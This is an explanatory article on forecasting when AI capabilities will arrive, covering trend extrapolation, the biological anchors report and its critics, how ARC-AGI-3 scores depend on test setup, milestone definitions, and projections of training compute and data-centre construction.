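# Forecasting when AI capabilities will arrive: what trends can predict and what stays uncertain

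## What a trend forecast is and what it leaves uncertain

A trend forecast takes a quantity that has been changing at a steady rate, assumes that the rate will hold, and calculates when the quantity will reach a chosen level. People have made such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, mostly by extending the growth of computing power, and a few were very accurate. In 1990, Ray Kurzweil extended the line of past progress in computer chess and predicted almost exactly when a program would beat the human world champion, which happened in 1997. The chess master David Levy had put the same question to participants in the World Computer Chess Championship in 1989. Of 43 people, one named the right year, thirteen guessed between 1992 and 1995, twenty-eight guessed 1998 or later, and one answered "never".

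*When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes this story and also a forecast that failed. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close, but it didn't. The chess trend predicted only when the chess match would be won. MIRI concluded that a forecaster needs a measure on which progress is regular enough to extrapolate and on which a given level reliably means that the capability has arrived. Nobody had such a measure for human-level AI.

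### From money to work

Nearly every forecast of when AI will be able to do some job is based on the same sequence of steps. Developers spend money on computing power, and use it with better methods to make a model better at prediction. Further training turns that into abilities, which people can then use to do real work.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. People count numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods and data let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer uses ten times the compute of 2020, with methods that need a third as much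 for the same result, effective compute is thirty times the 2020 level.

More compute directly lowers the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Some papers report the same quantity as log-perplexity. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives this loss as a function of compute, model size and data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards the model for successful answers or actions.

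Abilities are harder to measure with a single number. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Neither measures work done in an actual company, which is what most people care about.

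### Four ways to miss

Suppose the owner of a new café has seen sales rise and wants to know when she will sell 200 cups a day. Daily sales scatter around the trend line, falling below it on a wet Tuesday and above it on a sunny Wednesday. She also has only three weeks of receipts, so the true growth could be 3% a week or 6%. That difference hardly matters for next week's forecast but makes next year's unreliable. She may also be wrong about what drives sales. If she credits the new menu when the cause is spring, the trend may hold only until October. Finally, the council may dig up the street, which she couldn't predict from her receipts.

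Individual AI models land above or below the trend line, which shifts the forecast date a little. The slope of the line, when estimated from a few years of data, can also be wrong by enough to shift the date by a decade.

Trend forecasts are uncertain partly because of research feedback, the effect of AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. People did nearly all of that research during the period that past trends cover. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) describes an exchange about this at a talk around 2004. Kurzweil had projected Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, for decades past the arrival of human-level machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, asked him why the trend would continue unchanged once machines that think thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied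 that their faster research would keep it on track. Yudkowsky thought this got cause and effect backwards. Human thinking had produced the curve, so a change in who does the thinking should produce a trend break, a lasting change in slope.

MIRI uses a case from mathematics to warn about forecasting events outside the data. David Hilbert knew the field about as well as anyone alive, yet he got the order of three future proofs exactly reversed. In the early 1920s he told an audience that all of them would probably see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that some would see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that none would see the proof of a certain fact about a number built from the square root of 2. The last was proved within a few years and Fermat's theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open when MIRI told the story in 2013.

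An error bar computed from past data covers the scatter of the data around the trend and, if the forecaster is careful, uncertainty in the slope. It can't cover the possibility that the forecaster is wrong about what drives the trend, or that an event with no precedent in the data will change it. A narrow error band around a long, straight trend may only mean that neither has affected the data yet.

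### What keeps a trend going

Each AI trend continues because people keep paying, building or inventing, so it is useful to ask how easily that could stop. An eclipse is different, because a known law and the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon fix its date. AI progress is not deterministic in that sense, though people sometimes call it deterministic because some of its curves are so straight.

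Forecasts are most reliable when they are based on construction already under way. A half-finished data centre with its chips on order will probably be running in a year or two, even if investors change their minds in the meantime. The forecast stays reliable for about as long as existing orders last, and after that it depends on predicting future orders.

Scaling laws rest on measurement. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a formula to the results and checks it on a larger model. The regularity depends on the training method, not on anyone's enthusiasm. Applying the formula beyond the largest model anyone has trained is an extrapolation like any other.

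Other curves are straight only because the effort behind them keeps growing. Spending on AI is a clear example, and the gain in algorithmic efficiency is probably another, since more researchers with more chips look for improvements each year. Such growth can reach economic limits. A commenter from the chip industry, replying to a 2022 critique called *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, noted that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles roughly every 25 years. A factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080, so at least one of them must change before then.

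A trend may also continue by one measure and stop by another. The speed of a single processor stopped following Moore's law in 2004, which forced programmers to spread their work over many processors, but according to MIRI, computation per dollar continued to follow the trend.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, says three inputs have real predictive signal: compute trends, because hardware economics drive them; capital investment, because it reflects informed bets; and scaling laws, because they have been regular. Investment deserves less trust than the other two at long range, because even well-informed investors can change their minds within a quarter.

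### The biological anchors report

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that was the first full-scale forecast to separate the quantities that could be projected from the one that was unknown. It forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, enough to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and in what year somebody could afford it.

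*Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 study of the model, uses three projections to estimate available compute. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run rises from about $1 million to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's annual output. Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. Multiplying the compute each dollar buys by spending and algorithmic efficiency gives the effective compute available in any year.

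The requirement was the hard part. No one had trained a transformative model, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked to biology for reference points. The main approach computes

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the equivalent of a second of human thought. Cotra took the human brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP and added an order of magnitude, on the view that engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's. *P* is the number of adjustable parameters, about 3 × 10^14. The term *KP*^α converts parameters into the number of training examples needed, roughly 10^13, with the exponent α near 0.8. And *H*, the effective horizon, is how many subjective seconds pass before the model gets one useful piece of feedback. (It is a property of the training problem, and a different thing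 from the time horizon defined above.)

Multiplying the round figures gives 10^29 FLOP for each second of horizon. If predicting the next word is enough, *H* is about a second. If the model has to learn from projects that last a year, *H* is about 30 million seconds, and the compute required grows by the same factor. Cotra called *H* the biggest source of uncertainty and found every value from one second to several years plausible. The medians therefore range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

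Three further anchors widened the range. One equates training with the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP before adjustment. Another uses the size of the human genome as the parameter count. The largest takes all the computation done by animal nervous systems since neurons appeared, about 10^41 FLOP. That figure multiplies 10^16 seconds by a typical population of 10^21 creatures, each about as clever as a nematode worm and performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Cotra then discounted the low end of the range. If 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have a transformative model, and weaker versions of that argument count against anything up to 10^27.

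The three brain-based versions together received 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the growing-up anchor 5%. The remaining 10% went to the possibility that none of them would be enough. The resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Combined with the projections, it gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

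Cotra's comparison therefore had a huge range on one side and three curves, each entered as a single best guess, on the other. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that the final odds left out uncertainty about prices, spending and algorithms, and were therefore too narrow. It also argued that the price of compute would fall more slowly, which moved the date later. A reader pointed out in a reply that extra uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones, and the early dates turned out to be the ones that mattered.

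### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought it was misconceived to forecast AI's arrival from trends. He argued that the date depends on how much hardware is available, what people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need given that knowledge. In his view, only the first can be graphed, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to make the forecast fail.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by 2010. He estimated that the brain runs at about that speed, so he expected human-level AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Moravec forecast computing power almost perfectly but misjudged the AI capabilities it would produce.

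Yudkowsky argued that biology can't supply the missing information, because machines use computation differently from brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He also expected that, long before 2050, researchers would find a quite different route that needed less computation. He noted that the forecast fit "Platt's law", the old joke that strong AI is always thirty years away.

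Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still valued the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treated the estimate as a soft limit on how late the AI would arrive. He reasoned that once the brute-force route is affordable, somebody will have built the AI that way or by a cheaper method, so a new paradigm would bring the date forward without refuting the report. This is a fair answer to the point about cheaper methods, but it assumes that brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky disagreed with that assumption. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

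### How the report has aged

The stall has not happened. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and found that scaling laws had mostly held and that progress since 2020 had come from compute. Cotra had also been close on spending and chip prices. Her large miss was algorithmic efficiency, which she had projected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year against a forecast of 3.6-fold, according to figures Alexander took from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data.

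Cotra made this error by relying mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then lowered the rate because a transformative task seemed harder to optimise for. She acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this component. Even without that adjustment, the study's rate implies a gain of only 1.7-fold a year, compared with the observed threefold.

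Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from 2020 to the goal at about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it takes 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only one or two years. The error in the growth rate, which had seemed easy to estimate, therefore affected the forecast more than considerable confusion about the requirement did. When Crox put the observed growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

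Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one number was bad. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from the same year, disputes that. It argues that a chain of rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel; five such guesses leave a total error of less than a factor of five. If one guess has no connection to reality, averaging it with others doesn't help. The reply also counts the recent practice of letting models compute longer before they answer as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander sees the same change, a kink in time horizons around 2024, but considers it too small to qualify.

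For now, the reply has the stronger argument about the anchors themselves. The corrected date of 2030 is impressive because it matches what many people currently expect, but those people may be wrong. Nobody yet knows how much compute a transformative model takes, so nobody can say whether the anchors were well placed or just covered a wide range. The year 2052 is also still far off, and 30% economic growth is a much more demanding target than the human-level AI that most of the retrospective argument is about. We can already check the projected inputs against the record, and two of those projections were good and one was bad.

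Shorter-term forecasts have the same problem with slopes. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published predictions for the year's progress in software engineering. By 5 March, when she was working at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, she had found them much too conservative (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence).

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described how a model's loss over a broad mix of text falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. Its specific abilities improve less smoothly, and some appear abruptly. The smaller versions of GPT-3 nearly always failed at adding three-digit numbers, while the largest usually succeeded, and the loss curve didn't show where that change would happen. A company can therefore know roughly what loss its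 next training run will reach, and fund the run on that basis, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

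## Defining the capability whose arrival is to be dated

A forecaster has to pick an ability and say what would count as its arrival, because a loss curve doesn't show which abilities a new model will have. "General reasoning" is too vague because two people can watch the same model and disagree about whether it reasons generally, so nobody could show that a forecast of general reasoning was wrong.

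Suppose the forecaster asks instead when AI will learn unfamiliar puzzle games as well as a person does. This question is better, but someone still has to choose the games and decide whether the developer may train the model on similar ones. They also have to decide whether the AI must win every game or only half of them, and whether it may write its own code and keep notes. Another choice is whether a model that costs $1,000 per game should count, since a person will play one for about $15.

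A forecast also needs to define what counts as the arrival date. A company may demonstrate a capability internally months before releasing the model, and years may pass before most potential users adopt it. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered access to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. This gives two possible release dates, and neither is the date of first demonstration or of wide use.

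### What counts as success on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test reasoning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of controls. There are no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. The designers left out numbers, letters and recognisable objects so that knowledge of language or culture wouldn't help. They kept 110 of the games private.

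The launch paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), contains an unusually exact definition of success. An AI beats the benchmark when it needs no more actions than people do, averaged over private games that it is seeing for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that each had a single attempt. For every level, the baseline *h* is the number of actions that a middling successful player took. If the AI takes *a* actions, its score for the level is

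$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline player therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the last carries a third of the weight, so an AI that never finishes it can score at most two thirds. Only moves in the game count as actions, and the AI can think for as long as it likes between them.

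Even here, "human level" has two meanings. People can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But most testers didn't play every level as efficiently as the baseline, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48%. The threshold for forecasting when AI will match an average person is therefore about half the score the launch paper requires.

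### How the setup changes the answer

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. The foundation wanted to exclude specially written harnesses because they can include clever ideas from the people who wrote them. In one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. In another, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

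OpenAI objected that the official software was holding its models back. After every move, the software deleted the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

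ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own memory features. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The highest standard score Faisal reports is 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

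The foundation also runs a contest with much tighter limits. Each entry gets a single graphics processor, nine hours and no network access, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes one of the entries. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an openly available model and coding tools. The entrants built these systems specifically for the benchmark, so the scores are better evidence of how little computing the ability now needs than of how general it is.

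The definition of a capability can also include a condition on cost. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

| What an AI has to do | Result | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the human baseline with its developer's memory features | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Yes, in autumn 2026 |
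| Match it in the standard setup | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | No |
| Match it offline, on one processor, in nine hours | 72.56% (Tufa Labs) | No |
| Match it for what a person would cost | About $340 a game, against $18 (GPT-6 Astra) | Not by this model |

A prediction made in March that AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 is right by the first row and, so far, wrong by the second. There is a reasonable case for using either. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should manage with the standard setup, which is also the fairer way to compare different companies' models. The provider adapter is closer to how people actually use these models, and it contains no hints about the games. Such hints were ARC Prize's main complaint about special harnesses. The adapter score is therefore better for forecasting what people will be able to do with AI.

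A forecast that names the official leaderboard still leaves the test setup unspecified, because ARC Prize's public results list has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't label the setup. The list gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first figure comes from the standard setup and the second evidently from the adapter. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. Anyone who fits a trend to the list will count the change of software as progress in the models.

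People also disagree about which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines the score. The foundation concluded the opposite from the game in which Opus 4.6's score jumped to 97.1%, since the model could evidently perceive the grid well enough once it had a good strategy. Both could be right, because the smaller models in the contest may perceive the grid less accurately than Opus does. But if perception limits a model's score, that score is a poor guide to when reasoning will arrive.

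### Abilities that have to arrive together

"Multimodal generality" means competence across text, images, sound, video and physical action. It needs a separate test for each of these and a rule for combining the results.

One way to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) is by an average score across several abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper gives equal weight to ten components, including reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision, hearing and the ability to store new long-term memories. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57% in total and zero on storing memories. The breakdown is useful, but the total can mislead. A system could score 90% and still be unable to remember what a colleague taught it the day before, and few employers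 would consider such a system a general worker.

If the definition requires every component, the slowest one sets the date. In symbols, the arrival date *T* is the latest of the component dates, so

$$P(T \le t) \le \min_i P(T_i \le t)$$

The chance of having every component by year *t* can't be higher than the chance of having the least likely one. Suppose each of five components has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If they all depend on the same underlying progress and arrive together, the chance of having all five by then is also 50%. If they are independent, it is about 3%. In either case, averaging the five dates gives a forecast that is too early, unless the dates are all the same.

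Time horizons have differed widely between the components. In July 2025 Thomas Kwa of METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which estimated them from a range of existing benchmarks. For software, competition mathematics and science questions, the horizons were between 50 minutes and a little over three hours, and they were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but Kwa doubted that time horizon was the right measure for video. Answering a question about a long video may require only a few seconds of it.

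The growth rate matters more than the gap. A skill that is 64 times behind the leading skill needs six doublings to reach the leader's current level. That would take two years at one doubling every four months, but ten years at the rate of Tesla's driving system.

Computer use has improved a lot since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary programs, at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Percentages on different tests don't share a scale, so they can't be used to calculate how many months computer use is behind. If the definition requires 90% on each of the three tests, though, computer use is the only capability that hasn't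 yet arrived.

Physical action will probably take AI longer still, and many forecasts leave it out. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) exclude progress in general robotics. They note that the interfaces through which AI acts on the world, and the laws that govern them, will matter along with computing power. The exclusion is a sensible way to limit a report, but a date from such a forecast doesn't apply to multimodal generality if the definition includes physical tasks such as fixing a boiler.

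### Milestones that forecasters use

Most published forecasts date a milestone with a name of its own. Five of the common ones are:

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| 99% automation of AI research | AI does nearly all the work of AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | A single AI matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work |
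| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform people at every task |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |

The first and third come from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The automated coder test is based on what a company would prefer, and it is easier to pass than it sounds. If AI writes nearly all of a company's code and the engineers mostly review it, losing the AI could hurt the company more than losing the engineers, even though the AI can't do their whole job.

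Someone has to decide what the percentage in the 99% milestone measures, which could be tasks, hours or the value of the work. The remaining 1% also limits how much faster research can go. If AI instantly did the work that takes up 99% of the hours and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 100 times faster. If people also had to spend another 10% of the original hours checking each result, it would go only about nine times faster.

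Forecasters can also keep a milestone's wording but change their test for it. The AI Futures Project dates the automated coder partly by estimating the time horizon it would need at an 80% success rate. In early 2026 one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut that requirement from three years to one because the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

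The last two milestones in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. In both questions, the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues are therefore mistaken to explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The distinction is real, though, and their three stages of capability, deployment and social transformation are a good way to sort forecasts.

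An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the two answers should have been close. Most of the gap seems to come from asking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition move the answers by ten to fifteen years. So a forecaster who gives 2030 for an automated coder and one who gives 2047 for high-level machine intelligence may not disagree, while two who give the same date for different milestones probably do.

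### Mistaking the benchmark for the capability

When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI cited a 99.9% score on ARC Prize's test to declare the start of the AGI era (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize disagreed. It called the result a step change and a major milestone, but pointed out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had also warned when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the same view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

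Early experience with GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score, supports some of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. Being able to discover the goal of an unfamiliar game doesn't guarantee that an AI can do this, because office tasks, unlike game levels, usually give no signal when they are complete.

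OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so a game score can't settle whether a model meets that definition. The company reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its test of tasks from real occupations, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's two scores.

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that AI will only ever do what it does today. In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what machine learning could do, including tagging faces in photos, approving loans, transcribing speech and translating sentences. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, notes that the table had no entry for answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming or mathematics. Those were the abilities people cared about most by 2025. Someone could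 have accurately forecast progress on every task in Ng's table without foreseeing that AI would learn to program.

Economists have made the same mistake in forecasting AI's effect on the economy. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those would be profitable, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Total costs on these tasks would fall by about 15%, which raises productivity by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as a fair estimate for a slightly better version of the language models that existed at the time. But the 20% includes only tasks those models could help with, and the calculation keeps it fixed for a decade in which AI will learn to do other things.

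Erdil advises extrapolating only where AI already has some minimal competence. ARC-AGI-3 fits this advice, because scores of 0.1% to 0.5% gave forecasters no trend to extrapolate. According to a comment on Hacker News, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, guessed at launch that a leading model would max it out in about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it. It took about six months. For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil would estimate how much computing power, data and feedback a system needs to learn them, and then when developers will have enough.

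## Projecting compute: spending, chips and power

Computing power is the easiest of those three requirements to project. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, which pieces them together from company accounts, building permits and satellite photographs.

### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

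The fivefold annual growth in training compute comes from higher spending and better chips. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year, for a combined 5.2-fold increase. Chip progress contributes much less than spending, and it is less steady than an annual rate suggests. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

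An engineer would split the total differently:

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the peak speed of each chip, *u* is the share of that speed the training run achieves, and *t* is the length of the run. Developers can't raise *u* above 100%, so more efficient use of chips can't drive growth for long.

Run length has a limit too. Across 38 leading models, Epoch AI found that *t* grew 1.4-fold a year, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. But a developer who waits a few months can start with better chips and methods, so a very long run loses to a shorter one that starts later. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects the longest runs to reach it around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else made up for it, fivefold growth would then fall to about 3.6-fold. (Longer runs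 also cost more, so the 1.4 is already part of the 3.5. A forecaster who multiplies all three numbers together counts it twice.)

| What is growing | Growth per year | Range | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5× | 4–6× | 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | | |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | | 2023 |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 1.3–1.5× | 2020 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | | 2024 |
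| Computing power of the largest single data centre | 3.3× | 2.3–5.1× | August 2024 |

The evidence for the fivefold rate is weakest for recent models. The largest training run with a public estimate is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on what the leading companies haven't disclosed have been thin since early 2025. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the largest runs of 2026 continued the trend.

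### One training run and everything else

The training trend covers the compute used to train individual finished models. A company also needs compute for experiments, failed runs and serving users. Reinforcement learning is part of training a finished model, but companies rarely disclose how much compute it takes, so estimates can miss some of it.

A single training run can be small relative to its developer's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, counting each H100 at its peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Running at a third of peak speed, that capacity could repeat all of Grok 4's training in roughly two weeks.

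Forecasting pretraining loss requires knowing how much compute the largest training run will use. A company's total compute is more useful for forecasting the pace of research or the number of AI agents that could work at once. Total compute and the compute in the largest run can grow at different rates for a while because a company can move chips between uses, although the chips that serve customers earn the money that pays for the rest.

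Estimates of each company's total compute are also uncertain. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which implies that it had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI (2026) gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't reveal how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI found enough data to separate research compute from other compute at only three companies: Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai.

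The capacity to serve users can also grow faster than the chip count implies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of how many agents will be working in 2028 would be much too low if it were based on the growth of raw compute.

### What is already under construction

Construction already under way largely determines how much compute the world will have over the next one to three years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site, which draws as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Some equipment takes longer to get. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that several major makers of electrical equipment have full order books for the next three to four years. In some cities,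 a new grid connection takes seven to ten years.

Almost no one can open a giant site in 2027 unless work on it is already visible from the air. The upper limit of a near-term projection is therefore firmer than the lower one, since sites often open late and rarely early.

The limit applies to the world's supply, but a single company can expand its compute much faster by renting chips that others have already installed. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site. Nobody could have predicted this deal from satellite photographs of building sites.

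### How much to discount for delay

Announced projects are a poor guide to how much will be built, because announcing a data centre costs very little. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW of large new loads, nearly five times the state's record demand. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with the first 300 MW due in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no physical progress in satellite images and little on the company's website beyond a contact button.

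Estimates of delay differ mainly because they cover different sets of projects. The research firm Sightline Climate counted at least 16 GW of data center capacity due worldwide in 2026, of which only 5 GW was under construction, and expected 30% to 50% of the large sites to be late (Latitude Media, 2026). Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same forecast to a firm called Currence, but it also gave the same count of 777 projects, so forecasters shouldn't treat it as independent evidence. The satellite-analysis company SynMax provides better corroboration, having used satellite images to estimate that about 40% of sites were at risk of delay (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data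 center construction*).

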